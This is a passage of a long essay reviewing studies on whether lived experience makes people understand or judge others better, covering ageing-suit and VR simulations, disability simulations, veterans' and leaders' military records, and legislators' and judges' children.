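Psychologists often explain such results by projection, which means attributing one's own feelings to another person. Suppose a speaker says she found messages on her partner's phone. The listener once found messages on her own partner's phone, and remembers how angry she was. Where the speaker leaves something out, the listener fills the gap from her own memory. If the speaker was mostly ashamed, the listener may report that the speaker was angry.

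A memory could also interfere without being projected, by taking up attention that the listener needs for the speaker. Kang's team raised this possibility but did not test it. They found that listeners who generally paid more attention to the present moment were more accurate, but only if they had not had a similar experience. Perhaps attentive listeners who had been through something similar were partly attending to their own past.

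Researchers could distinguish projection from distraction by asking observers how they had felt when the same thing happened to them. Mistakes caused by projection should lean towards the observers' own former feelings, while mistakes caused by distraction should be just as likely to go in any other direction.

Hodges and colleagues found that new mothers projected their own experiences onto the mothers they watched, but guessed no worse than the other women. This makes sense if the first weeks with a baby are much alike for many women, because what one mother remembers will then often be true of another. Projection is more misleading when two people have been through the same event and reacted differently, as with Werner's two widows, one from a happy marriage and one from an unhappy one. A language model has no marriage of its own to confuse with a widow's, but it could make a similar mistake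 by attributing to her the feelings that most widows write about.

### Bereaved students and new fathers

Some studies appear to show that experience helps. In *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy*, Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues (2021) compared 15 students who had not lost someone close with 18 who had and were still grieving. The first group included any students who had lost someone they barely knew or thought about. Both groups looked at pictures of strangers, such as a man standing in a graveyard, each labelled as showing physical pain, psychological pain or no pain. The bereaved students scored higher on perspective-taking for the pictures of psychological pain, but the groups did not differ reliably in how much pain they saw, how much concern they felt or how willing they were to help.

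The study measured "perspective-taking" by asking students to rate how well they could imagine the stranger's situation. The researchers had found the pictures through an image search and had no record of what the people in them felt, so they could not check whether anyone had imagined it correctly. Since most people believe that having been through something helps them understand it, bereaved students would probably rate themselves higher even if they understood the man in the graveyard no better than anyone else. The result shows that they were more confident, but confidence differs from empathic accuracy and may sometimes reduce it.

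The largest studies concern fathers. In *Men's Empathy Toward Children's Emotions Across the Transition to Fatherhood*, Veistola, Bos and colleagues (2024) tested 1,046 men in two studies. They expected fathers to be more compassionate towards children and better at reading their emotions. The men rated their compassion for children in pictures, some of them distressing, such as one of a child among collapsed buildings. They also saw photographs of children's eyes and chose which of four words described each child's emotion.

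In the first study, men whose partners were expecting their first child reported more compassion than childless men, averaging 7.95 against 7.63 on a scale from 1 to 9. Fathers of infants scored in between. In the second, fathers of infants, with or without older children, were more compassionate than childless men. Neither study found that fathers or expecting men were better than childless men at recognising emotions. Fathers in the first study recognised 64% of complex emotions such as jealousy and worry, while childless and expecting men each recognised 67%. In the second, fathers with several older children and no infant did slightly worse than childless men on basic emotions such as happiness and sadness, at 79% against 83%.

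All these differences are small, and the studies compared different men at one time instead of following the same men into fatherhood. The studies also don't quite test (b), because the men were judging children and had all been children themselves, so in that sense they all had the relevant lived experience. The fathers also had practice in looking after children, which is closer to what Watanabe's physiotherapists had with stroke patients. The physiotherapists apparently learned from their practice, but the fathers' practice apparently didn't help them read the eyes of a child they didn't know. Veistola and colleagues suggest that fathers of older children may rely less on such signals because their children can tell them what is wrong.

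### People who came through it

In the studies of mothers and fathers, people with closer experience tended to care more. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) found an exception in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*. They asked people to judge someone who had failed to endure something distressing, such as bullying. People who had endured a similar event judged the failure more harshly than either people who had never faced one or people who were still going through one.

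Kellogg Insight's *I (Don't) Feel Your Pain* describes an experiment in which researchers recruited people at a polar-bear plunge, an event where participants jump into freezing water. The recruits read about someone who had signed up for a plunge but backed out, then reported how much compassion they felt for that person. The researchers found the same pattern when they induced a distressing experience themselves. That matters because people who get through bullying may have been tougher or harsher to begin with, which could otherwise have explained the result.

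The researchers attribute the effect to memory. People who have come through an ordeal tend to see it as less difficult than others do. They may remember that the water was cold but no longer feel how much they wanted to turn back. If so, a person can have an experience and later lose some of her grasp of what it was like. This is a problem for the view that having been through something is enough for understanding under (a). It also explains why the new mothers and the fathers of infants showed more concern, since they were still going through the experience.

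According to the Real Good Center, people who had come through an ordeal were more compassionate than others towards people who were also coping, and less compassionate only towards those who weren't. The friend who had emigrated at the father's age and stuck it out might be very kind to him while he was coping, but lose patience if he wanted to go home. Livne‐Tarandach, Jazaieri and Rabelo (2024), in *Previously endured distress reduces the quality of the compassion extended toward sufferers*, report a related effect at work.

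For (c), this is a practical problem, because people choose advisers on the opposite assumption. In Quartz's *The science of empathy*, Ruttan's team describe asking people whether a teacher who had been bullied or one who hadn't would be more compassionate to a bullied pupil. People overwhelmingly chose the one who had. A less compassionate adviser can still judge well, since someone who has survived bullying may be right that a pupil can get through it, and may know how. The experiments measured how harshly people judged but did not establish how harsh a fair judgement would have been.

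### Other people's reports

If imagination and memory both mislead, people might predict their feelings better by asking someone who has had the experience. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). In one experiment, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written, and could use these to imagine the date. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Participants nevertheless believed that information about the event itself would help them more than a stranger's report.

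This supports Pettigrew's answer to Paul, that people can make reasonable decisions about an experience they have not had by learning how it went for others. But one person's report is a good guide to another's feelings only when people react alike, as students apparently did to a five-minute date. They may react less alike to having children. Gilbert's reports were also given soon after the experience. If Ruttan's team are right about memory, the father would have learned more from emigrants in their first winter than from those who had settled in long ago and remembered the move as fairly easy.

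The most useful report for understanding someone else is their own. Kang and colleagues cite experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), which found that people judged others more accurately when they asked them directly, but not when they tried to imagine their point of view. Israelashvili and colleagues found that telling observers to imagine the speaker's feelings, or to imagine themselves in her place, made no reliable difference to their accuracy. Asking can therefore help outsiders, including artificial ones, provided the other person is there to answer and willing to tell the truth. Franka's neighbours might not have learned how Klaas was by asking her, because she would probably have told them he was fine.

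### Experiences that last for years

These studies mostly covered single events or the first months of parenthood. None tested whether old people understand old age better than the young do, or whether veterans understand soldiers better than civilians do. When an old man or a veteran tells outsiders that they can't understand, he usually means an experience that lasted years and changed what he notices and cares about. A study built on a three-minute video about a cheating partner is weak evidence about experiences of that kind.

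The videos may also have tested what outsiders find easiest to understand. Like Landmann's visually impaired listeners, outsiders may follow the sad parts of a life well but have trouble with its routines. Nearly all the studies of similar experience asked about feelings, mostly bad ones, which people recognise from other parts of their own lives. Observers with experience might have done better if asked what a new mother does between three and five in the morning, or which of her visitors help. They might also have known what to ask her, but people watching a video can't ask questions.

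The speakers' own ratings are also an imperfect standard. In Israelashvili's first study, the women rated their emotions about a year after the recording. By then, some of them may have felt that the experience hadn't been so bad, as Ruttan's participants did. If so, an observer who correctly saw how upset they were in the recording would have received a lower accuracy score.

Old age would be a good subject for better research. A woman of 75 has been 40, so if having been through something is what matters, she should understand a woman of 40 better than the younger woman understands her. That comparison would still be open to dispute, because being 40 in the 1990s was different from being 40 now, and some older people are slower to read faces. A better study would test the same people before and after they emigrate, retire or go to war, using videos of people already in that situation. Any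 improvement would have to exceed that of a similar group who also saw the videos twice but didn't go through the change. The pregnant women in Hodges's study would have been ideal, since most of them could have watched the videos again as mothers within a few months.

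## Experiments that simulate another person's situation

Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow old, lose their sight or become homeless, but they can randomly assign volunteers to a half-hour simulation. This avoids one weakness of the studies of mothers and betrayed partners. Simulation is also relevant to machines because most plans for giving an artificial agent experience rely on it. If (b) is true and a simulation supplies enough of the missing experience, people who go through it should describe old, blind or homeless people more accurately than people who don't. Researchers have seldom tested this and have mostly asked participants how they feel about these groups.

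### Age simulation suits

Car makers began using prototypes of age simulation suits in the 1990s to show engineers what older drivers find difficult. Goggles blur and narrow the wearer's view, and ear protectors muffle sound. A collar and stiff wraps around the elbows and knees restrict the joints, and gloves dull the sense of touch. Weights on the trunk, wrists and ankles make every movement harder.

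Frigerio, Charadram and colleagues (2026), in *Aging-Simulation Experience in Dental Education*, tried parts of a suit that simulates old age on 63 dental students in Geneva. The students took 21 seconds on a staircase when carrying almost 18 kg of weights, compared with 16 seconds without them. With ear protectors on, they recognised 6.4 of nine spoken words instead of 8.7. Gloves that made their hands tremble increased the time they needed to thread a needle from 3 seconds to 18. They could not read any letters on an eye chart through goggles that imitate cataracts.

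Frigerio and colleagues conclude that the suit reproduces the physical limits of age realistically. The students rated the scenarios 4.3 out of 5 for realism, but their average age was 25, so they had little basis for judging. The experiment included no old people for comparison. Most old people see much better than someone who can't read even the largest letter on an eye chart.

Gerhardy, Schlomann and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of age simulation suits on psychological and physical outcomes*, compared the results of five earlier experiments with published norms for each age group. The suits slowed and weakened young people in nearly every test, but usually not to the level typical of people over 65. In one test of leg strength, young men in a suit stood up from a chair about 24 times, whereas men in their early sixties typically manage about 16. Yet when Schmidt, Gerhardy and colleagues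 (2023), in *“If this is what it means to be old…”*, asked a group with an average age of 25 how old they felt in the suit, the average answer was 71. The suit apparently can make young people feel much older than they perform, whereas someone who really is 71 may move more slowly and find it normal.

### What wearers learn about old people

Gerhardy and colleagues also reviewed the psychological effects of wearing a suit, mostly on students and staff in health care. They measured effects in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. Between the start and the end of a session, wearers' attitudes to old people improved by 0.33 and their empathy by 0.54. In the few studies with a control group, wearers' attitudes improved by 0.29 more than those of the control group, but their empathy improved by only 0.07 more, which is practically nothing. In one trial, the control group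 wore placebo clothes such as a white wig, and their attitudes improved about as much as those of the people in suits. Perhaps imagining oneself old for half an hour is enough to improve attitudes. Students on a course about ageing may also give the answers they think their teachers hope for.

Lee and Teh (2020), in *"Suiting Up" to Enhance Empathy Toward Aging*, ran one of the better trials, with first-year pharmacy students in Malaysia. All the students attended a workshop where they talked with older people about their medicines. A randomly chosen group also spent about ten minutes in a suit that simulates aging, walking, combing their hair and picking up a coin. The analysis covered 120 students, 52 of whom had worn the suit. On an empathy scale from 20 to 140, the suit group gained 1.7 points and the others 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three months later, both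 groups' scores had returned to their starting levels. Lee and Teh say in the abstract that the suit improved students' understanding of physical limitations, but the two groups rated their own understanding of these about equally. They seem to base the claim on suit wearers' answers to open questions, such as that they could hardly feel a coin.

The Geneva study of dental students had no control group. The students' scores on the same scale rose from 115.0 to 116.9, only slightly more than the scores of the pharmacy students who did not wear a suit.

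We could learn little about (b) even from a large gain on this scale. The scale measures students' own views on empathy in health care, and a student can value empathy highly while being wrong about what an old man finds difficult. Some of the studies in the review by Gerhardy and colleagues also tested knowledge. In one, Brazilian medical students who wore simulation gear reported more empathy afterwards, but their average score on a quiz of facts about ageing fell from 11.6 to 10.9. The average for another group, who had a class on myths about ageing instead, rose from 11.1 to 17.6. In a randomized trial in Egypt, by contrast, nursing students who had lectures and a simulation gained more than twice as much knowledge of normal ageing as students who had only the lectures. The simulation may have made the lectures easier to remember, but it also lasted three hours, so those students may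 have had more teaching.

A person can learn facts about ageing in general without knowing what a particular old person thinks and feels. None of the outcomes in the review measures empathic accuracy, but the pharmacy students' comments suggest what such a test might find. They learned about blurred vision and numb fingers by wearing the suit. One student learned from talking to two women at the workshop that one was divorced and had to look after herself alone, and that the other had been unable to have children.

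Wearing the suit can also make people more pessimistic about old age. Schmidt, Schlomann and colleagues (2022), in *“Aging Means to Me… That I Feel Lonely More Often”?*, had 40 people with an average age of 61 wear a suit for about 45 minutes while they did tests of strength, balance and walking. Afterwards, the participants expected more loneliness in their own old age and less chance to keep learning and developing, each by about half a standard deviation. They became, if anything, slightly more optimistic about physical decline, and several said they were relieved to have managed the tasks so well. Their views of old people in general did not change. In the 2023 study, 126 adults thought worse of both old people and their own ageing after wearing the suit, with effects between 0.27 and 0.44. Neither study had a control group, but participants had less reason to give the answers a teacher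 would want, because the suit was not presented as a lesson in empathy.

Surprisingly, wearing a weighted vest can change what people expect of their friendships. The review describes a similar change among 306 French health workers, 32 of whom named loneliness as a difficulty of old age before wearing the suit and 76 afterwards. Their reasoning may have been sound, since people who can't follow a conversation often stop going to dinners. But the suit gave them no evidence about how many friends old people have or whether old people keep learning. Wearers had to rely on what they already believed, much as listeners use their own memories to fill gaps in someone else's story.

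People who know an old person are better able to fill in what the suit leaves out. In the 2023 study, the researchers asked participants what wearing the suit was like while they still had it on. None of the young adults expressed sympathy with old people or insight into their lives, but 15% of the middle-aged adults did, some of them with a particular relative in mind. One said they could now more or less imagine how their mother felt at 89, though the researchers had no way of checking this with her.

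An ageing simulation suit can help with some practical judgements even if the wearer doesn't learn how older people feel. Gerhardy and colleagues describe an experiment in which wearers blamed their difficulties on their surroundings, such as the narrow aisles of a supermarket, rather than on the suit. The reviewers count this as a failure to learn about ageing, but a shop designer might count it as a success because she can widen the aisles. The suit can help her notice that an aisle is too narrow or a label too small, though she would still need to ask some customers whether she had found the right problems.

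### Becoming homeless in a headset

A suit changes the wearer's body but leaves her in the same room, whereas virtual reality can change everything she sees and hears. In 2015 the film-maker Chris Milk called it the "ultimate empathy machine". Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *Building long-term empathy*, using a 15-minute story in which the participant becomes homeless. She loses her job, sells her belongings but still can't pay the rent, and has to live in her car. The police impound the car, and she spends the night on a bus, where one man comes unpleasantly close and another tries to steal her bag. Some participants went through the story in a headset, where they had to look around the car for their toothbrush. Others read it and imagined it happening to them.

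In the first experiment, with 117 people, the headset group reported more empathy immediately afterwards, but the groups did not differ reliably over the following eight weeks. Attitudes to homeless people worsened in both groups during that time, though less in the headset group. And 82% of the headset group signed a petition for affordable housing that would have raised their taxes, against 61% of the readers. A second experiment, with 439 people, added a group who went through the story on an ordinary screen and another who only read facts and statistics about homelessness:

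| What participants did | Empathy they reported (1 to 7) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Read facts and statistics | 4.79 | 75% |
| Read the story and imagined it | 5.31 | 63% |
| Went through the story on a screen | 5.21 | 66% |
| Went through the story in a headset | 5.16 | 85% |

People who read the statistics reported the least empathy, but they signed more often than people who read the story, and not reliably less often than people who wore the headset. So reported empathy alone does not explain why people signed. The experiments also do not test (b), because they did not check participants' ideas against any homeless person's account.

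The story came from a documentary and from interviews with homeless people in the area. The headset therefore conveyed testimony, limited to what the designers had learned and chosen to include. The participants' choices didn't change the story, so nobody could find out what would have happened if they had called a cousin before the rent was due. Anyone building a simulated world to teach a machine about homelessness would face the same problem. If the builders don't know that people in shelters worry about their shoes, the machine won't learn it from the simulation.

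In another virtual reality experiment, van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (*Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, 2018) told students that they would spend a day in the life of someone at their university, called either James or Steve. In the headset, they saw his body in a mirror, unpacked his suitcase, gave a talk about him to a class and exercised in his gym. Then they played games for money with a partner whom they believed to be James or Steve. Students who had experienced their partner's day reported trying harder to see things through his eyes than students who had only walked around a virtual laboratory, but this does not show that they understood him better. They did not feel more concern for him, and they were no more generous or trusting in the games.

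The "cognitive empathy" in the title refers to this reported effort. The study could not measure how accurately people judged the partner's thoughts, because the researchers had invented both students. In the experiments of Eyal and colleagues, such effort did not make people more accurate.

Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021) pooled 43 studies in *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*. Virtual reality made people feel more for others but did not improve their grasp of others' perspectives. It was also no better at raising empathy than cheaper methods such as reading about people and imagining their lives. This agrees with the studies of new mothers, in which closer experience went with more concern but no more accuracy. People wearing a headset don't have to imagine the situation themselves, which may be why virtual reality stirs feelings easily but gives little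 practice in working out what somebody else thinks.

### Blindfolds and wheelchairs

Schools, charities and employers have long used simpler simulations to teach people about disability, such as having them put on a blindfold, wear earplugs or cross a campus in a wheelchair. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, had people attempt difficult tasks while blindfolded. Afterwards, they judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than people who had not been blindfolded did. In a second experiment, blindfolded participants also predicted that they would cope less well and adapt more slowly if they went blind themselves.

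Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017) found a similar mix of sympathy and discouragement in *Crip for a Day*. Students who simulated dyslexia or problems with hearing, sight or movement felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless than before, and more afraid of becoming disabled. They felt warmer towards disabled people, but no more comfortable interacting with them. In one of the two experiments, they became less comfortable and felt more pity. Herrera and colleagues mention a schizophrenia simulation in which participants listened to intrusive sounds for 15 minutes and came away with a poorer opinion of people who have the illness.

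A study that measured only warmth, which increased, could easily miss these results. They count against the idea that any amount of an experience improves understanding, because the people who had briefly simulated blindness made the more pessimistic judgements. Silverman and colleagues did not test the judgements against the lives of particular blind people, so the experiment shows that participants' opinions changed, but not that the new opinions were wrong. Still, the participants had learned how well a sighted person manages in a blindfold, and they applied this to people who had been managing without sight for years.

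### Becoming blind and living blind

Briefly wearing a blindfold shows a sighted person, at best, what it is like to become blind. It doesn't give them the skills that people acquire after losing their sight, so they can misjudge what it is like to live with blindness. For example, a sighted woman might put on a blindfold for ten minutes and try to make tea. She can't find the cups, pours water over the counter, is frightened of the kettle, and concludes that a blind person could not safely live alone. Her neighbour, who went blind twelve years ago, keeps her cups in one place, hears the pitch of the water rise as a cup fills, and can think about other things while she makes tea.

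The simulation is inaccurate for most people even as an imitation of becoming blind. Sight usually fails over months or years, many people who count as blind can still see something, and people born blind never became blind. Ageing is even more gradual. A man whose hearing has faded over twenty years compares it with last year's, if he thinks about it at all, while someone in an age-simulation suit compares it with that morning's. The 61-year-olds in the 2022 study felt about 52 before they put on the suit and 81 while wearing it. If people of 81 also tend to feel younger than they are, wearing the suit did not feel the way being 81 usually does.

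People who have not adapted to a condition tend to misjudge those who have. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied patients with kidney failure who spent many hours a week connected to a machine that cleaned their blood. The patients reported their moods several times a day for a week. Their moods were about as good as those of healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be far more miserable. A short simulation is likely to strengthen that expectation, because it ends before anyone can adapt. Ruttan's team found that people who have come through an ordeal seem to make the opposite mistake and remember it as easier than it was, so they too can misjudge someone who is still going through it.

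Simulations exaggerate some hardships and leave out others, so participants can't correct for the error simply by discounting what they felt. A blind woman's worst problem may be employers who never call back, or strangers who seize her arm at a crossing and address their questions to her husband. A blindfold can't reproduce this treatment when everyone in the room knows it is an exercise. The industrial designer Patricia Moore came closer. From 1979, when she was in her twenties, she spent about three years going out disguised as a woman in her eighties, with clouded lenses, plugged ears and splinted joints. Strangers took her for an old woman. Some ignored or short-changed her, and a gang of boys beat and robbed her. She learned things about old women's lives that people wearing ageing suits in a classroom could not, but unlike an old woman, she could take off the disguise when she went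 home.

People in a simulation know that it will end. This removes much of the fear, so the experience is milder than the real one. It also removes the reason to adapt, so participants seem more helpless than they would eventually be. For example, someone blindfolded for ten minutes has no reason to learn to use a white cane. Instructors who teach blind people to get around often train under a blindfold for many hours and learn the techniques themselves. This should give them a better idea of what a blind person can do, though they also know they can take the blindfold off.

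The emigrant's child could simulate the father's move quite easily by spending two weeks in Cape Town. Much of the experience would be real, including the traffic on the left, the unfamiliar shops and the evenings without friends. But because the child would have a return ticket, they would probably put up with the loneliness rather than join a club, and they would not bother to look for a doctor.

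## Records of how life experience changes decisions

Most people who have lived through a war or moved to another country could not end the experience at will. Researchers can study how such experiences affect judgement by looking at people whose decisions are on record, such as heads of state, legislators and judges. These studies come closer to testing claim (c), that only someone with the experience can judge well.

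People who go through an experience usually differed from other people before it. Armies turn away recruits with bad backs, and people who enjoy risk may be keener to enlist or emigrate. Comparing veterans with civilians therefore partly measures what the veterans were like before they enlisted, a problem researchers call selection.

Even when researchers can rule out selection effects, a record shows only what someone decided, not whether the decision was good. If former soldiers start fewer wars as presidents, they may have learned from combat how much harm war does, or combat may have made them too timid to oppose an aggressor. To show that an experience improved people's judgement rather than just changed it, we need a standard for good decisions that doesn't assume that either those who had the experience or those who didn't were right.

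### Heads of state who had been soldiers

In 2004, John Kerry, a decorated Vietnam veteran, promised that as president he would wage war "with the lessons I learned in war". His opponent, George W. Bush, had served in the National Guard but never seen combat. Kerry was claiming that living through war gave him authority on what to do as well as on what war is like. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2014) used data on more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 to examine whether such backgrounds affect leaders' militarized behavior.

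They recorded whether each leader had served in a national army without seeing combat, had been in a combat zone, or had belonged to a rebel group. For each year in office, they noted whether the leader's country had started a militarized dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a war. The records of disputes end in 2001. Their main model was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that a leader starts a dispute in a given year:

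ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × service without combat + *b*₂ × combat + *b*₃ × rebel + controls

Each of the three background variables is 1 if it applies to the leader and 0 if it doesn't. The controls include the country's material power, whether it was an autocracy, the leader's age, and whether another country had challenged it in the previous five years. The model thus compares leaders with different pasts in otherwise similar positions. In a 2012 manuscript of the paper, Horowitz and Stam give these predictions, based on about 10,700 observations:

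| Leader's background | Predicted chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Service with combat | 13% |
| Rebel | 17% |
| Service without combat | 18% |
| Rebel, and service without combat | 24% |

They calculate that service without combat raises the probability by 55% compared with no service, and that a rebel past raises it by 58% compared with none. In absolute terms, each increase is about six percentage points. Leaders who had served without combat were also more likely to start full-scale wars, but the result for former rebels was not statistically reliable.

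Horowitz and Stam suggest that military service makes people comfortable with using force, while combat also teaches them to fear it. Rebels are a different case because people who take up arms against a state are probably unusually willing to take risks to begin with. If the explanation for soldiers is right, a leader who served without seeing combat may judge worse than one who never served, just as a few minutes in a blindfold can leave people with a worse idea of blindness. But the table gives little support to Kerry's claim, because leaders who had seen combat started about as many disputes as leaders who had never served.

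In autocracies and military regimes, leaders with combat experience were more likely to start disputes. Horowitz and Stam think this is partly because such regimes promote men who have learned that violence works. A country that expects a war might also choose a soldier to lead it, and the danger would then explain both his background and the dispute. To test this, they looked at leaders who took over through the regular procedure after a predecessor died of natural causes, as a vice-president does. Service without combat was still associated with more disputes. Combat was too, and its estimate was about 60% as large, but uncertain because there were only 761 observations. In countries that had been free of disputes for five years, the two estimates were nearly equal. The evidence that military service makes leaders more willing to use force is therefore stronger than the evidence that combat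 makes them cautious again.

None of this shows which leaders judged better. Horowitz and Stam say they studied willingness to take risks, not competence, and leave for later research whether the leaders who start more disputes also win them. Winning would be an incomplete standard, because a leader can win a war he could easily have avoided. Historians could instead compare what leaders expected of a war, such as its length and death toll, with what happened. If combat veterans made more accurate forecasts, fighting would seem to have taught them something true about war, whatever they decided to do.

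### Militant leaders and veterans

Doctor, Hunter and Ligon studied the leaders of armed groups active between 1989 and 2013. In a summary published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, they report that groups whose leaders had military experience averaged 5.2 terrorist attacks a year, killing about 30 people. Other groups averaged 3.3 attacks, killing about 10. In their statistical models, a leader's combat experience more than doubled the predicted number of attacks and more than tripled the number of deaths, while formal military training was associated with fewer deaths.

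Horowitz and Stam found nearly the reverse among heads of state, for whom military service without combat was associated with more disputes. The two studies measure different things, and selection may explain much of the contrast, because a group fighting a brutal war has many experienced fighters to choose its leaders from and many occasions for attacks. Even if combat did cause the extra attacks, it may have made these leaders more effective by their own standards, though almost anyone else would say that an experience that leads a man to kill three times as many civilians hasn't improved his judgement.

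Surveys of ordinary veterans also give mixed results. *The more combat experiences that veterans endure, the less hawkish their foreign policy positions are* (Dolan, 2020) describes a survey by Travis Endicott, himself a veteran, of 200 American veterans and 999 civilians. Endicott asked whether they had witnessed any of five things, including gunfire exchanges and the deaths of civilians, and asked the veterans whether they regretted anything they had taken part in. Veterans were more hawkish than civilians overall, but they were less hawkish if they had been through more of these events and also felt more regret. What they saw may have led to regret that made them wary of war, or they may have turned against the war for other reasons and then come to regret their part in it.

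A study of Israeli soldiers deals with selection much better. Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik (2013), in *The Political Legacies of Combat*, used the health scores that the Israeli army gives recruits. Their method works like this:

1. Most Jewish Israelis have to serve, but a recruit's health score largely determines whether he is eligible for combat.
2. A slightly weak knee, say, can keep a man out of combat but should not affect what he thinks about peace talks.
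3. So if men with better scores later hold different views about peace, combat is the likely reason.
4. Researchers can then estimate how much combat itself changed the views of men whose scores decided whether they fought.

The second step is an assumption, since poor health could affect a person's politics in other ways. Grossman and colleagues found that combat made men more hostile to the Palestinians, less willing to compromise and more likely to vote for hawkish parties. The effect appeared among men who had served during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, but not among those who served mostly in the calmer years after 2005. It came mainly from men who had grown up in left-wing, centrist or moderately right-wing homes. Former combatants from far-right homes were to the left of non-combatants from similar homes.

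Soldiers who started from opposite positions and moved towards each other may have been learning from the same facts. But they had also been through the same training, which teaches soldiers to see the other side as an enemy and could produce the same pattern. Grossman and colleagues found some evidence for that explanation, and some that threatening encounters increase prejudice. A soldier who searches houses at night learns a good deal about how people behave during those searches, but it would be a mistake for him to infer from this how they would behave under a peace agreement.

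Whether combat improved these men's judgement is politically contentious. Researchers could avoid some of the dispute by asking former combatants and others to predict the results of opinion polls among Palestinians. If the combatants predicted better, that would be evidence that they had learned something about the people they fought, even if the two groups still disagreed about what Israel should do. Soldiers also draw different conclusions from heavy fighting. openDemocracy's *In Israel, intense combat spurs peace activism* reports that it can turn some of them into activists against the occupation.

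The prospect of fighting can change people's views too. Erikson and Stoker, cited by Grossman and colleagues, studied the lottery that decided which young Americans the army would call up first for Vietnam. Men more vulnerable to the draft turned more against the war. Those of the same generation who served supported the war slightly more than those who didn't, but the lottery could not separate the effect of serving from other differences between the two groups.

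### Legislators with sons and judges with daughters

The Intercept (2017) describes *No Kin in the Game*, a study of 249 votes related to conscription by 3,963 members of the US Congress during the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Members with draft-age sons were 10 to 17 percent less likely to cast hawkish votes than members whose only draft-age children were daughters. Having a draft-age son doesn't teach a parent what combat is like, so the most likely explanation is that these members had something to lose. The votes don't show whether they gave proper weight to a danger their colleagues were imposing on other families or put their own sons before the country's interests.

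Comparing parents of sons with parents of daughters is a good way to avoid selection. People choose their friends and often their experiences, so a judge with many feminist friends may have chosen them because she was already a feminist. But once a judge is having a child, she doesn't normally choose its sex, which is close to random. Researchers can therefore treat it as a natural experiment, in which chance assigns people to groups.

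Glynn and Sen (2015), in *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, studied judges on the US Courts of Appeals. They collected 990 cases from 1996 to 2002 about women's rights or discrimination against women, mostly employment disputes. They determined how many sons and daughters 224 of the judges had, and these judges had cast about 2,500 votes. Glynn and Sen counted a vote as feminist if it at least partly favoured the woman or the side representing women's interests.

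The study compared judges only with others who had the same number of children. This was necessary because a judge with four children has about a 94% chance of having at least one daughter, compared with about 50% for a judge with one child, and people who want large families may have different politics from people who don't.

Judges with at least one daughter cast feminist votes 7 percentage points more often than judges without daughters. The paper writes this as "7%", but it means about seven more feminist votes in every hundred, such as 42 instead of 35. The gap between judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents was about 15 points, so having a daughter seemed to matter almost half as much as party. The 7-point estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 13 points.

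Glynn and Sen considered several explanations. If daughters lobbied their fathers, each additional daughter should have added to the effect, but the first accounted for nearly all of it. If judges wanted to protect their daughters, they should have been tougher on defendants in criminal cases, and they weren't. Glynn and Sen thought it plausible that a judge wanted to protect his daughter's job prospects, or that he had learned from her about problems that women face. They lean towards learning because the effect was clear among male judges but not among female ones, who would have less to learn. This is weak evidence, because the comparison included only 26 women and the difference between the estimates, 8 points for men and 5 for women, could easily be due to chance.

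If learning is the right explanation, it is evidence against (c) as much as for it. The fathers had not been pregnant at work or lost a promotion to a less qualified man. They had lived for years with a daughter who might face such things, as Collins's domestic servants had lived alongside their employers. Being a father was their own experience, but what they learned from it about discrimination came from someone else's life. It is less clear that they would have learned as much from a few conversations or a good book, since a judge can stop reading at any time.

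The votes also don't show that judges with daughters decided more correctly. Someone who thinks the courts were too hostile to women's claims will see an improvement, while someone who thinks judges should apply the law without regard to their families will see a bias. Checking whether higher courts overturned the decisions would not settle this, because the judges on those courts may be influenced by their own children. Researchers could test more directly whether judges learn from having daughters by asking them factual questions, such as how often employees who complain of harassment later lose their jobs. A judge who knew the facts better could better assess whether a plaintiff's story was plausible, even if he then ruled against her on the law. Researchers who ask language models to decide court cases or play war games have the same difficulty finding a standard for correct decisions.

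### Whether the daughter effect is real

Glynn and Sen took their method from Ebonya Washington, an economist who studied legislators. In *Female Socialization*, which covered the four congresses from 1997 to 2004, she reported that members of Congress with a higher proportion of daughters voted more liberally on reproductive rights. Costa and colleagues later found little evidence of the effect in more recent congresses, and suggested that party discipline had become too strong for legislators to vote according to their family experience.

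In *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023) tested that suggestion with data on 20 congresses, starting in 1981, when the parties were less divided. If polarization had suppressed the effect, it should have been strong in the early years, but they found no effect then either. On a 0-to-1 scale of liberal voting, each additional daughter was associated with an increase of 0.056 in the period Washington studied, but only 0.019 over all 20 congresses, with a plausible range of −0.010 to 0.049. They had confirmed Washington's original result with freshly collected data, so she had not made a mistake. Only the legislators she happened to study showed the effect, and they showed it throughout their careers.

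Reports that having a daughter changes a parent's decisions may be a case of the file-drawer problem. Researchers can look for this effect in many countries, institutions and periods. Some will find it by chance and publish, while those who find nothing don't publish. Government Executive's *Having a Daughter Won't Make You Vote Democratic (or Republican)* (2014) describes a published exception, a study that found daughters had no effect on parents' political ideology in 36 countries.

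Judges may have more freedom than legislators to depart from their party. But Glynn and Sen's finding rests on one group of judges over seven years, much the same years in which Washington found her effect. Their claim that daughters affect only cases about women is also less certain than it looks. In about 3,000 cases of all kinds, the simplest estimate of the effect was 4 points, which is too imprecise to rule out either 0 or 7. Researchers could easily test the finding again on judges appointed since 2002. Until they do, it seems best to treat it as plausible but possibly due to chance.

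### Living abroad

Emigrants choose to leave, so selection is a serious problem in research on them too. But some of these studies use tasks with right answers, which is an advantage over the research on leaders and judges.

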